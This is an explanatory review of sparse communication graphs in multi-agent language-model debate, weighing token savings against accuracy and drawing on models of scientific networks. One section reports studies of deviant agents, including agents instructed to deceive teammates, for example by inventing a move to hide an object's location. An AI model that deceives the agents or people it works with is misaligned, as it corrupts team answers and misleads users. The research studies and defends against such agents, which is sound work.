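# Sparse communication in multi-agent debate: how far it contains a deviant agent and what it costs the team's reasoning

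## What does each agent in a debate hear?

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then vote on the team's answer. Each agent is one running copy of a large language model, with its own instructions and record of the conversation. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to improve models' reasoning and factual accuracy. The literature has grown quickly since. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) covers 141 studies, 14 of them from 2023 and 70 from 2025.

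In 72.2% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, every agent reads every other agent. This is expensive because each answer goes into every other agent's input, and it lets a false claim reach the whole team directly. Letting each agent read only a few peers saves tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Researchers have also proposed it as a way to contain errors, but corrections have to travel over the same links as the errors.

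### From first answers to a vote

Li, Du and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*. In round 1, each agent answers alone. The agents are often copies of one model, so the system samples their text with some randomness to make the answers differ. From round 2 onward, each agent receives its peers' answers and reasoning from the previous round and writes a new answer. The agents may still disagree after the last round, so a majority vote over their final answers decides the outcome.

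Let y(i, t) be agent i's answer in round t, and let N(i) be the set of its neighbours, the agents whose answers it reads. For t > 1, y(i, t) depends on the question, the neighbours' previous answers y(j, t − 1) and, in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the agent's own previous answer y(i, t − 1). The team's answer is the most common of the answers y(i, T), where T is the last round. The formal statement in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has the same form, with N(i) covering the whole team.

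Each agent receives plain text from its neighbours. In their prompt for mathematics problems, Li and colleagues list the peers' solutions one after another, each under the same label, and ask the agent to treat them as additional information. The prompt doesn't include the peers' names or track records.

How far a message travels in one round depends on when the agents write. In simultaneous debate, all agents write at once and read afterwards, so a message crosses one link per round. Other systems run the agents in a fixed order within each round, so a message can travel down a whole line of agents before the round ends, though each agent on the way still has to pass it on.

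### The communication graph

A communication graph is a map of who reads whom. Each agent is a point, and a link between two agents lets each read the other's last answer. An agent's degree is the number of neighbours it has. The density of the graph is the share of all possible links that are present. With V agents there are V(V − 1)/2 possible links, so a graph with E links has density

D = 2E / (V(V − 1)).

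Six agents in a ring have six links, so D = 12/30 = 2/5. Six agents in a complete graph, where every agent reads every other, have fifteen links, so D = 30/30 = 1. Li and colleagues compared these two graphs with two intermediate ones, at densities 3/5 and 4/5, in which each agent has three and four neighbours respectively. A ring becomes sparser as the team grows, since every agent keeps two neighbours while the number of possible links rises. With twenty agents, its density is 2/19.

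| Six agents in a | Links | Density | Degree | Longest distance between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain | 5 | 1/3 | 1 or 2 | 5 links |
| star | 5 | 1/3 | 1 or 5 | 2 links |
| ring | 6 | 2/5 | 2 | 3 links |
| complete graph | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 link |

How far a message has to travel depends on the network's shape as well as its density. The chain and the star have the same density, but a message needs five steps to cross the chain and two to cross the star. Agents read nothing in round 1, so an answer from an agent k links away can arrive in round k + 1 at the earliest. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coordination among agents, allowed for this delay. On tasks that involve the whole network, it set the number of message rounds to twice the longest distance between agents plus one, which would be seven for a ring of six. Debates tend to have far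 fewer rounds.

Degree also determines how much of what an agent reads comes from any one neighbour. The theoretical paper *Debate or Vote* (2025) models revision as a tally in which an agent starts with weights on the possible answers and updates them by the counts of its neighbours' answers. In this model, a false answer from one neighbour is half of what an agent in a ring reads and a fifth of what an agent in a complete graph of six reads. A ring therefore exposes fewer agents to the false answer, but that answer is a larger share of what each of them reads.

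### Mistaken, misinformed and deceptive agents

A deviant agent is any agent that puts a false claim into the debate. It may be mistaken, because it miscalculated or made something up. It may be misinformed, because it reasoned honestly from a false document. Or it may be deceptive, pushing a claim because someone instructed it to or tampered with it so that it would.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates faulty agents, which follow the procedure but produce wrong answers, from adversarial agents, which may do anything, including sending different messages to different neighbours. It assumes that honest agents cannot tell the two apart. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied misinformed agents by giving some agents a false passage relevant to the question, without warning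 them that it might be false or telling them to deceive. Such a passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the model and the task. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied deception by having five agents work out where an object had ended up after a series of moves that none of them had seen in full. One agent knew the final location and tried to keep the others from finding it, for example by inventing a later move.

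A single deceptive debater is a realistic assumption. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) points to systems that take in model outputs from third parties or outside tools, where the operator does not control every participant.

The distinction matters for the graph because agents also relay messages. A mistaken agent can drop its claim once a correction reaches it, so Lee and colleagues describe faulty agents as only temporarily unreliable. A correction sent to a misinformed agent has to outweigh a document in the agent's prompt. A deceptive agent will keep its claim whatever it reads, and it is unlikely to pass the correction on.

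### Adopting a claim and changing the vote

An agent is exposed to a claim when it reads it, and adopts the claim if it then gives it as its own answer. Becker and colleagues define an adoption rate as the probability that an uninformed agent that disagreed with a source in one turn gives that source's answer in the next.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, sharpen this separation by following one false claim and sorting agents into four groups by their messages: those the claim has not reached, those that have received it without asserting it, those that assert it or pass it on, and those that explicitly reject it. In their experiment with six copies of the model Grok 4.3, an average of 0.667 neighbours adopted a planted claim in a ring and 1.667 in a complete graph. The rate per exposed neighbour was one third in both because the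 prompts displayed reliability scores and the model followed them in every decision. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how gullible models are, but the experiment does isolate the effect of exposure: the complete graph produced more adoptions only because more agents read the claim.

Whether a deviant agent changes the final vote also depends on how many honest agents are already wrong. Suppose six agents, one of them deviant, vote on a yes-or-no question. If all five honest agents start out right, two must switch to the false answer for a 3–3 tie and three for a majority. But if two are already wrong, the deviant's vote creates the tie without anyone switching.

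Becker and colleagues separated the effect of a deviant's vote from its influence on the other agents. They compared three-agent debates containing one misinformed agent with a majority vote among three agents that had the same exposure but did not communicate. On questions of moral judgment, debate scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower than the vote for all three models tested. The other two agents could outvote the misinformed one when there was no discussion, but some of them adopted its answer during debate. On the other two sets of questions, debate was not significantly better than the vote.

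A deviant can also prevent a correct majority without winning one for its false answer. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the four agents other than the potential deceiver reached a majority for the true location in 72.50% of runs when everyone was honest and in 14.17% when one agent lied. About half of the failures under deception were majorities for the false location, and in the rest the agents reached no majority or agreed that they did not know.

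### A false claim and its refutation in a ring of six

For example, six agents numbered in order around a ring might be solving a word problem about ticket sales. Each agent reads its two neighbours, so agent 1 reads agents 2 and 6. Agent 1 has assumed that all the tickets cost the same. Agent 4, directly opposite, has noticed the line in the problem that rules this out. The other four have not considered whether the prices differ. All six write at the same time.

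| Round | Ring: can first read the false claim | Ring: can first read the refutation | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody; agent 1 holds it | nobody; agent 4 holds it | nobody reads anything |
| 2 | agents 2 and 6 | agents 3 and 5 | every agent has both messages |
| 3 | agent 3 if agent 2 repeated it; agent 5 if agent 6 did | agent 2 if agent 3 repeated it; agent 6 if agent 5 did | |
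| 4 | agent 4, if 2 and then 3, or 6 and then 5, repeated it | agent 1, if 3 and then 2, or 5 and then 6, repeated it | |

The two columns for the ring show the same effect on both messages. The missing links delay each message and make its arrival depend on what the agents in between write.

Suppose the debate stops after round 2 and the four undecided agents believe whatever they have read. In the ring, agents 2 and 6 side with agent 1, agents 3 and 5 side with agent 4, and the vote is 3–3. In the complete graph, all four have read both messages, so the vote depends on which is more convincing. If the refutation is, the vote is at least 5–1 for the truth; if the claim is, it is at least 5–1 against. The ring therefore limits the spread of the error and the refutation equally, to three agents each.

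A third round lets the messages meet in the middle, but the refutation still cannot reach agent 1. Even if agent 1 was merely mistaken and would have conceded immediately after reading the refutation, the debate ends before it can.

Beyond this delay, how much the ring blocks depends on the relays. Suppose each agent repeats a message in the round it first reads it with probability r, independently of the others. A message from agent 1 reaches agent 4 in round 4 if both relays on at least one side of the ring repeat it, which has probability 1 − (1 − r²)². For r = 1/2 this is 7/16, or about 44%. For r = 9/10 it is 96%, so the ring delays the message but does little to stop it. The formula is the same for claims and refutations, so the truth has an advantage only if agents are more likely to repeat it. The order of arrival may create this difference, because agent 3 reads the refutation before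 the claim, while agent 2 reads the claim first.

An agent can also repeat a claim without adopting it. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, only agents that adopted the claim passed it on, but in an ordinary debate an agent can quote a claim to dispute it, and the next agent still reads it. Honest agents can do considerable harm by passing on a false claim. When Yan and colleagues had the deceiver give one false testimony and then leave, the share of runs in which the remaining agents found the truth was 46.67 percentage points lower than when it left without testifying. Every agent in that experiment could read the public discussion, so it shows the effect of relaying but does not test a sparse graph.

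Messages also lose content when agents relay them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, argue that agents in the middle weaken distant messages by paraphrasing and summarising them, and that omissions accumulate with each step. They propose showing an agent the original messages from two or more steps away, which in a ring of six would amount to giving each agent four sources instead of two. The evidence on how much content relaying loses is mixed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, distributed facts among agents discussing ethical disputes and tracked which important ones survived three rounds. With GPT-4.1, the retention score was 0.465 in a complete graph, where every agent reads every other, and 0.360 in a chain, where facts must be relayed. With Gemini 3, the scores were almost equal, at 0.767 and 0.775. Both models dropped facts even in the complete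 graph.

A designer who removes links therefore needs to compare how many false claims and how many corrections the missing links block. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measure both by counting how often the team's final answer flips. They force one agent to be wrong on questions the team had answered correctly, or give it the right answer on questions the team had missed. The two rates apply to different numbers of questions, so equal rates don't mean equal effects on accuracy. Suppose a team is right on 80 questions out of 100 before either intervention. If a sparser graph prevents a false claim from overturning 5% of those 80 answers, it saves four correct answers, but if it also prevents a correction from rescuing 20% of the other 20, it loses four.

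## Does hearing fewer peers hurt an honest team?

Cutting links in a team with no planted deviant saves tokens and, in most experiments, changes average accuracy by a few percentage points at most. Honest agents still make mistakes, so they pass both errors and corrections to each other. Accuracy changes little either because the effects of these errors and corrections roughly cancel, or because the messages change the team's answers less than one might expect.

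### Token costs

A complete graph of n agents carries n(n − 1) messages per round. If each agent reads at most k peers, as in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), the number of messages is at most nk. With six agents, a complete graph carries 30 messages and a ring carries 12. With twenty agents, the counts are 380 and 40.

Token use falls by less than the number of messages, because every agent also has to read the question and write its own answer. Li and colleagues, who counted only input tokens, found that the ring used 41.5% to 53.5% fewer of them on text tasks, with 60% fewer messages.

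Token savings look smaller when researchers count output as well. In *PEAR*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran debates among five agents that critique one another's answers. Their system, in which each agent hears two peers, used about 32,300 tokens per question, 12% fewer than the 36,700 used when each agent hears all four others. Guan and colleagues varied the density of links in a team of agents that writes code. Lowering the density from 0.7 to 0.3 cut total tokens by 10%, and the share of problems solved fell from 84.2% to 82.9%. When agents at density 0.3 also saw messages from two steps away, the team solved 86.0% and still used slightly fewer tokens than at density 0.7.

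### Six agents at four densities

The case for sparse debate goes back to a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, who compared the four six-agent graphs described earlier. The agents answered one type of competition algebra problem (from MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and mathematics questions with images (MathVista). They also judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred as more helpful or more harmless. Each experiment with a GPT model used 100 questions, and each with Mistral 7B used 500.

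Most of the variation between runs came from the first round. Li and colleagues therefore generated one set of first answers and reused it for all four graphs, so that only the later discussion could differ. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Complete graph | Density 4/5 | Density 3/5 | Ring (2/5) | Input tokens saved by the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
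| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

The ring matched or beat the complete graph in every row, by up to two points. But accuracy didn't rise steadily as links were removed. At density 3/5, between the two, it was below the complete graph in five of seven rows. The best density was 4/5 on MATH and 3/5 on GSM8K. If hearing fewer peers helped in itself, the pattern would probably be more regular.

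With 100 questions, a two-point gap is two questions. Suppose that on ten questions only one of the ring and the complete graph is right, the ring on six and the complete graph on four. Ten fair coin tosses split six to four or more unevenly about 75% of the time. Reusing the first answers makes the comparison between graphs less noisy, but it ties all four results to one draw of answers, and a different density might do best on another draw.

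These results are evidence against a large loss in accuracy. If the ring had lowered accuracy by ten points on most tasks, the experiment would probably have shown it. The results are too weak to establish that sparse debate is more accurate, although Li and colleagues present some of them that way.

### Why less reading might help

Li and colleagues offer two reasons why a sparse graph could match or beat a dense one, one of which concerns how an agent responds to the solutions it reads. They define Q(n, p) as the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading n solutions, of which a share p is correct. They estimated it on three GSM8K questions by giving a single agent two to five solutions, matching the four densities. Reading more solutions helped the agent on easy questions, where most solutions were right, but misled it on hard questions, where most were wrong.

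An agent that follows the majority would behave this way. Suppose each peer is right with probability 0.7 and the agent tosses a coin when there is a tie. The agent is right 70% of the time after reading two peers' answers and 84% after reading five. If each peer is right with probability 0.3, the figures are 30% and 16%. On a benchmark with both kinds of question, the gains and losses partly offset each other. In both cases, agents also move towards the answer that most of them already hold, so many of the changes would not alter the final vote. Three questions can illustrate this mechanism but are too few to show how often it operates.

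The other proposed reason is that agents in sparse graphs take longer to agree. Once all six agents give the same answer, they almost never change it, and Li and colleagues found that sparse teams took more rounds to reach that point. The researchers interpret the extra rounds as useful deliberation, by analogy with the finding that models do better when they reason longer, but they don't test whether teams find the right answer during those rounds.

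*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) offers a simple explanation for the delay. Suppose that each time a minority agent reads a peer who holds the most common answer, it adopts that answer with probability a. When most agents already agree, reading k peers multiplies the remaining disagreement by (1 − a)^k each round, or by (1 − a)^(kt) after t rounds of revision. Only the product of peers and rounds matters, so two peers for six rounds should produce as much agreement as four peers for three. In teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B working on hard word problems, these two settings reached agreement of 0.66 and 0.69, on a scale where 1 is unanimity. The match was looser in debates with a single revision and on questions where the agents disagreed widely at the start.

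On this account, cutting links mostly delays agreement. In some models of groups, the delay itself helps because members keep disagreeing until someone finds a better answer.

### Comparisons on newer models

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison of fixed graphs on six newer models and four benchmarks, with five agents and five rounds. Averaged over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was 69.0% in the complete graph, 68.1% in the chain, 67.9% in the ring and 67.4% in the star. Their text gives averages about seven points lower, but the gaps between graphs are nearly the same. The complete graph beat the ring in 16 combinations and lost to it in 8.

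The gap between the two networks varies by task and is sometimes larger than the average. The complete graph scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, which mainly test knowledge. With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, the ring scored ten points lower. On MATH-500, where single agents solved only 14% to 35% of the problems, the ring scored higher for four of the six models, by seven points in one case. This loosely fits the idea that reading more from peers misleads agents on hard questions, but individual gaps are uncertain because each combination of model and benchmark was tested on only 100 or 200 questions.

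Communicating in a ring clearly hurt performance in *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Teams of five agents proposed formulas to fit a set of data, and every graph had the same budget of 50 model calls per problem. The score was logarithmic, so one extra point means a tenfold smaller error on new data. On 100 problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the ring scored on average 0.33 points lower than five agents that never communicated, or roughly twice the error. The median loss was only 0.01, but the ring did worse on 75 problems and better on only 21. The scores of the star and the complete graph were not statistically distinguishable from those of agents that never communicated.

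The ring teams also explored the least, proposing a median of two distinct forms of equation per problem, compared with seven in the complete graph and 8.5 without communication. But unlike in the ring used in ordinary debate, each agent read only the agent before it, and the agents wrote in turn. In the complete graph, all agents wrote at once. The harm may come from writing in turn or from reading only one agent, so this result doesn't show what happens when a debater reads two neighbours instead of five.

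The same experiment shows that a team's score depends heavily on how it chooses its answer. Shi and colleagues obtained these scores by searching every round for the formula that best fitted the training data. When they instead returned the most common formula of the last round, as a final vote does, the complete graph fell 0.78 points behind the agents that never communicated. Its agents had found good formulas during the debate, but a different formula was often the most common in the last round.

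### Which peers, and for how many rounds?

Even if two peers are enough, which two an agent hears might matter. Some systems choose peers by estimated trust, including the one in *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether simpler ways of choosing work as well. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered questions from five benchmarks over 14 rounds, and each agent read two peers per round.

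Average accuracy was 76.3% in a fixed ring, 76.9% when each agent read two randomly chosen peers each round, and 77.1% when each read one fixed neighbour and one random peer. It was 76.5% when the amount of disagreement determined the communication graph, and 76.3% when the method learned from other questions which links to keep. All of these methods used about 57,000 tokens per question. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna on three of the benchmarks. Neither the ring nor the disagreement-based method was demonstrably better than random peers in any of the twelve combinations of the four models and three benchmarks.

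The number of rounds had a much larger effect on token use. With random peers, stopping at round 3 gave 77.3% accuracy with 12,400 tokens, against 76.9% with 57,400 tokens at round 14. Stopping early therefore used 78% fewer tokens, a larger reduction than Li and colleagues got by removing links. Accuracy was already near its peak between rounds 2 and 5. GPT-4.1 on GSM8K was an exception, with accuracy rising from 91.3% at round 3 to 96.0% at round 14.

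This fits poorly with the idea that sparse debate works because it allows longer deliberation. Agents may well have kept disagreeing in the later rounds, but most of those rounds did not improve their answers on average.

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of two peers matters little, but they did not test a complete graph, so their results don't show whether hearing all seven would be better. The short debates also used random peers. In a ring of eight, an answer can travel at most two steps by round 3, so three of the other seven agents cannot have influenced a given agent. With random peers that change every round, all seven first answers may have influenced it by then. A ring stopped at round 3 might do equally well, but these results don't establish that.

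### Debate compared with a vote

A team can also vote on its agents' first answers, which saves all the tokens they would use to read one another. *Debate or Vote* compares this option with debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. The averages below are in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
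| Complete graph, two revisions | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Sparse graph, two revisions | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Complete graph, five revisions | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse graph, five revisions | 71.6 | 67.5 |

With two revisions, both kinds of debate did better on average than a single agent but worse than the vote. The difference between the graphs was much smaller than the difference between debating and not debating.

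The paper explains this with the tally model of revision introduced earlier. Let b(i) be the share of agent i's weight that lies on the correct answer, which is also the chance that it gives that answer. Let S be its total weight. The agent reads d answers, which in this model include its own, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears. Its expected new share is

(S·b(i) + the sum of b(j) over the agents it reads) / (S + d).

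If the agents it reads have an average share equal to its own, the sum is d·b(i) and the expression reduces to b(i). A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. For example, an agent with three of its five units on the correct answer reads five agents who are all at 60%. On average it reads three correct answers, which leaves it with six units out of ten, still 60%. In any one debate it may read five correct answers and rise to 80%, or none and fall to 30%, but these movements cancel on average.

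The condition always holds in a complete graph of identical agents, because they start with the same weights and read the same answers. It can fail in a ring. If four agents each start with one unit of weight out of two on the correct answer, and only agent 1 answers correctly, then agents 1, 2 and 4 each read one correct answer among three, and their shares on that answer fall to 2/5. Agent 3, opposite agent 1, reads no correct answers, so its share falls to 1/5. The agents it reads, itself included, now have an average share of 1/3, so its share should rise on average in the next round.

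But the expected losses of agent 3's neighbours cancel out its expected gain. Agent 3's expected share rises from 0.200 to 0.250, while those of agents 2 and 4 fall from 0.400 to 0.375 and agent 1's stays at 0.400. The team's average stays at 0.35. The same calculation works for any graph in which all agents have equal total weight and the same number of neighbours, since the team then counts every answer equally often. In this model, replacing a complete graph with a ring changes how quickly the agents come to resemble one another, but not the expected share of correct answers.

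This can still affect the vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them all agree but leaves their average accuracy at 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time. On arithmetic questions, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and the vote on five first answers 99% of the time, presumably because the wrong answers were scattered. After three revisions, the vote was right 67% of the time in the complete graph and 81% in the sparse one. Fewer links may have preserved more of the initial variety, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because individual agents also got worse and were right only 49% to 54% of the time during debate on the complete graph. On formal logic, the sparse graph did worse than the complete one, at 44% against 50%.

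Measured accuracy matches the model's predictions only roughly. In the complete graph, the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents barely changed over five rounds on medical questions, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. In a direct test on the sparse graph, the researchers reran the next round five times from the same point. The average change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3 points.

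Earlier studies, including that of Li and colleagues, found that debate outperformed voting. *Debate or Vote* attributes some of these gains to software that failed to recognise correct answers in the agents' text. On GSM8K, debate scored 75% and voting 67% when an older method was used to extract the answers. With a strict answer format, voting scored higher, at 94% to debate's 89%.

The disagreement continues in newer work. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, voting over independent answers scored lower on average than every fixed graph, often by a wide margin. But their baselines may be weak. They report 82.5% on GSM8K for a single Qwen2.5-14B agent, while the model half its size scored 87.1% alone in *Debate or Vote*. The question samples differ, but the larger model's lower score suggests that prompts or answer extraction also contributed to the gap.

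### Corrections that a sparse graph could lose

An experiment in *Debate or Vote* suggests that missing links could still block corrections, even if debate adds little to a vote. Agents reach correct answers during debate, but some then abandon them. The researchers locked each agent into the correct answer once the agent gave it, so that peers could no longer change its mind. With five revisions in the sparse graph, average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 83.6%, compared with 76.9% for the vote.

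This figure overstates what peers contribute. An agent that keeps sampling new answers will sometimes get the right one by luck, especially on a question with two options, and the lock keeps every such answer. The lock also requires knowing the right answer. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, accuracy improved to 74.4%, still below the vote.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to separate the effect of hearing peers from the effect of answering again. In one condition, each agent saw its own previous answer in place of its peers' answers. On hard word problems, accuracy rose by 18.2 points from about 10%, compared with 16.4 points in a debate on a complete graph. The two methods were within five points of each other on all three benchmarks, but debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per agent that still contributed independent answers. Agents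 did improve during debate. In teams of ten on the same word problems, 8.8% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.5% from right to wrong. But if agents improve about as much without hearing anyone, many of those changes would still happen if a link were removed.

These findings come mostly from copies of one model with the same information, which have little to tell one another. The tally model gives even a sound refutation the same weight as any other answer, so it cannot represent an agent that changes its mind because an argument is good. Several papers describe when this neutral result would not hold. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, the expected share of correct answers rises if agents weight messages by a confidence that tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training models to criticise answers more accurately. *Efficient Multi-Agent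 Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the neutral result alongside a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the tally model assumes a fixed list of possible answers, which open-ended writing lacks.

Missing links should hurt a team more when one agent is stronger than the rest. Li and colleagues tested this with a star network of five Mistral 7B agents and one GPT-3.5 agent, which was the stronger model on their harmlessness task. Debate scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre, where all the others could read its output, and 65.8% with it at the edge, linked only to the central Mistral agent. A vote without debate scored 64.0%.

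The gap of 1.2 points is about one question in a hundred. These scores are averages over the rounds of the debate, so they fall when GPT-3.5's answers spread more slowly, even if the team's final accuracy is the same. The round-by-round results show the delay more directly. GPT-3.5 sharply improved the weaker agents' accuracy in round 2 when it was at the centre. When it was at the edge, its answer reached only the central agent in round 2 and could influence the other four only from round 3, after the central agent had rewritten it.

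## Can slower communication prevent early agreement on a wrong answer?

Slower communication can prevent early agreement on a wrong answer in some models of human groups, which economists and philosophers developed well before language models debated. In these models, a group may abandon the right option after a few unlucky results, and slow communication gives a dissenting member time to prove the others wrong. But this benefit appears only under fairly narrow conditions, and debate lacks some of the features that produce it, so the longer disagreement that Li and colleagues saw in sparse teams may not be an advantage.

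### Four researchers and two treatments

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how scientists should share results. Each scientist chooses between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one, which may be slightly better or slightly worse. Every round has the same steps:

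1. Each scientist uses the treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. Those who chose the new treatment see how well it worked.
3. Each scientist updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of her neighbours.

Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if every scientist goes back to the old treatment, the group can never discover its mistake.

Zollman illustrates this with four researchers, A to D, who give the new treatment a 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 chance of being better. Only C and D test it, because only they think it is better. Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D each get a result that counts slightly against it. Such a result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance that both get one is 0.16. Each such result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better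 by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

In a complete graph, all four researchers apply both results and end up below 0.5, so nobody tests the new treatment again. Zollman points out that D would have continued if she had not known C's result. The last column of the table extends the example to a ring in which C and D are opposite each other, so each reads only A and B.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After round 1, complete graph | After round 1, ring |
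|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D keeps testing. If her next result is also unfavourable, her belief drops to 0.46 and she stops. But once she has had three more favourable results than unfavourable ones, B's belief reaches 0.59 and B starts testing too. C reads B, and one favourable result from B is enough to make C resume testing. If each new result is favourable with probability 0.6, D has about a 42% chance of getting B to test before she stops herself, whereas the chance of recovery in the complete graph is zero.

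The missing link can also do harm. If C's result is unfavourable and D's is favourable, the two cancel out in the complete graph and both researchers keep testing. In the ring, C doesn't hear D's result, so C's confidence falls to 0.41 and C stops testing.

### Ring, wheel and complete graph

To find out which effect is larger, Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten scientists with random starting beliefs, where the new treatment was always better. He compared the ring and the complete graph with a wheel, which is a ring in which one agent is also linked to everyone else. He ran 10,000 simulations on each graph and stopped each one when everyone had returned to the old treatment or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

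Agents in the ring found the truth most often at every size, followed by those in the wheel and then the complete graph, but the order for speed was the reverse. Bala and Goyal had already shown something similar for an infinite line of agents, who are certain to find the truth under mild assumptions. Adding a few agents whom everyone reads, a "royal family", removes that certainty because their bad luck can mislead the whole population at once. The wheel's hub is also read by everyone, but the number of links seems to matter more than their unequal distribution, because the complete graph has no hub and did worse than the wheel.

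Zollman then simulated every graph of three to six agents. Among the six-agent graphs, sparser ones succeeded more often, and density predicted success better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable graphs were so sparse that removing any one link would have split the group in two. However, the gains were modest and slow. Success rates for six agents all lay between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from 200 to 1,400 rounds.

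The simulations also show how the sparse graphs avoided mistakes. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete graph as in the most reliable six-agent graph. When only one agent was still testing the new treatment, the complete graph was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

### When the advantage disappears

Zollman thought the ranking of the three graphs would hold whatever the treatments' success rates. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings and found no detectable difference in many of them. The ring's advantage over the complete graph, which they call the Zollman effect, appears when the two treatments are almost equally good, the group is small and each agent gathers little data per round.

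Zollman had set the success rates at 0.5 for the old treatment and 0.501 for the new one. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per agent in each round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 0.51, and zero from 0.525 upwards. This is probably because higher rates produce fewer misleading batches, so a sparse graph has fewer misleading results to keep from spreading. By a short calculation, about 46% of 1,000-trial batches at 0.501 contain fewer than 500 successes and so make the new treatment look worse than the old one. The share is 25% at 0.51 and 5% at 0.525.

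Larger groups also have less to gain from slower communication, because they collect more data in total. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, agents reached the truth in 99.12% of runs on the complete graph and 100% on the ring. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete graph.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete graph more reliable in this version of the model, so their results narrow Zollman's claim without reversing it. But they question limiting communication as a remedy, because it hides data from people exactly when good data are scarce, and because a group can also avoid giving up too early if its members are stubborn, keep trying both options or demand more evidence before deciding.

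A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this objection. Its agents sometimes try the option that looks worse to them. They earn more in the ring if they rarely do this, and more in the complete graph if they do it often. Agents that explore on their own don't need limits on the results they hear from one another, and they benefit from hearing more of them. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrink when the better option is easier to recognise.

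### Searching for the best solution

Researchers often model problems with more than two possible answers as a landscape, where each position is a solution and its height is the solution's quality. A rugged landscape has many local peaks, so someone who only makes small improvements can get stuck on a low one. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups on such landscapes and concluded that less connected groups can do better on complex problems, because their members don't all quickly settle on the first good solution found.

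*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested this with people in 256 online experiments. Groups of 16 searched a landscape with the qualities thought to favour slow networks, but they did better when information could spread quickly. Mason and Watts attribute the result to how individuals chose between exploring new solutions and using known ones. People copied their neighbours only partially and imprecisely, which kept enough variety in the group for fast sharing to help.

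The experiment provides limited evidence about cutting links, because all eight of its graphs gave each person three neighbours, for a density of 1/5. The graphs differed in average path length (the average number of links separating two people), which ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. The experiment therefore compared faster and slower arrangements of the same number of links, and it doesn't show that people would do better with fifteen neighbours than with three.

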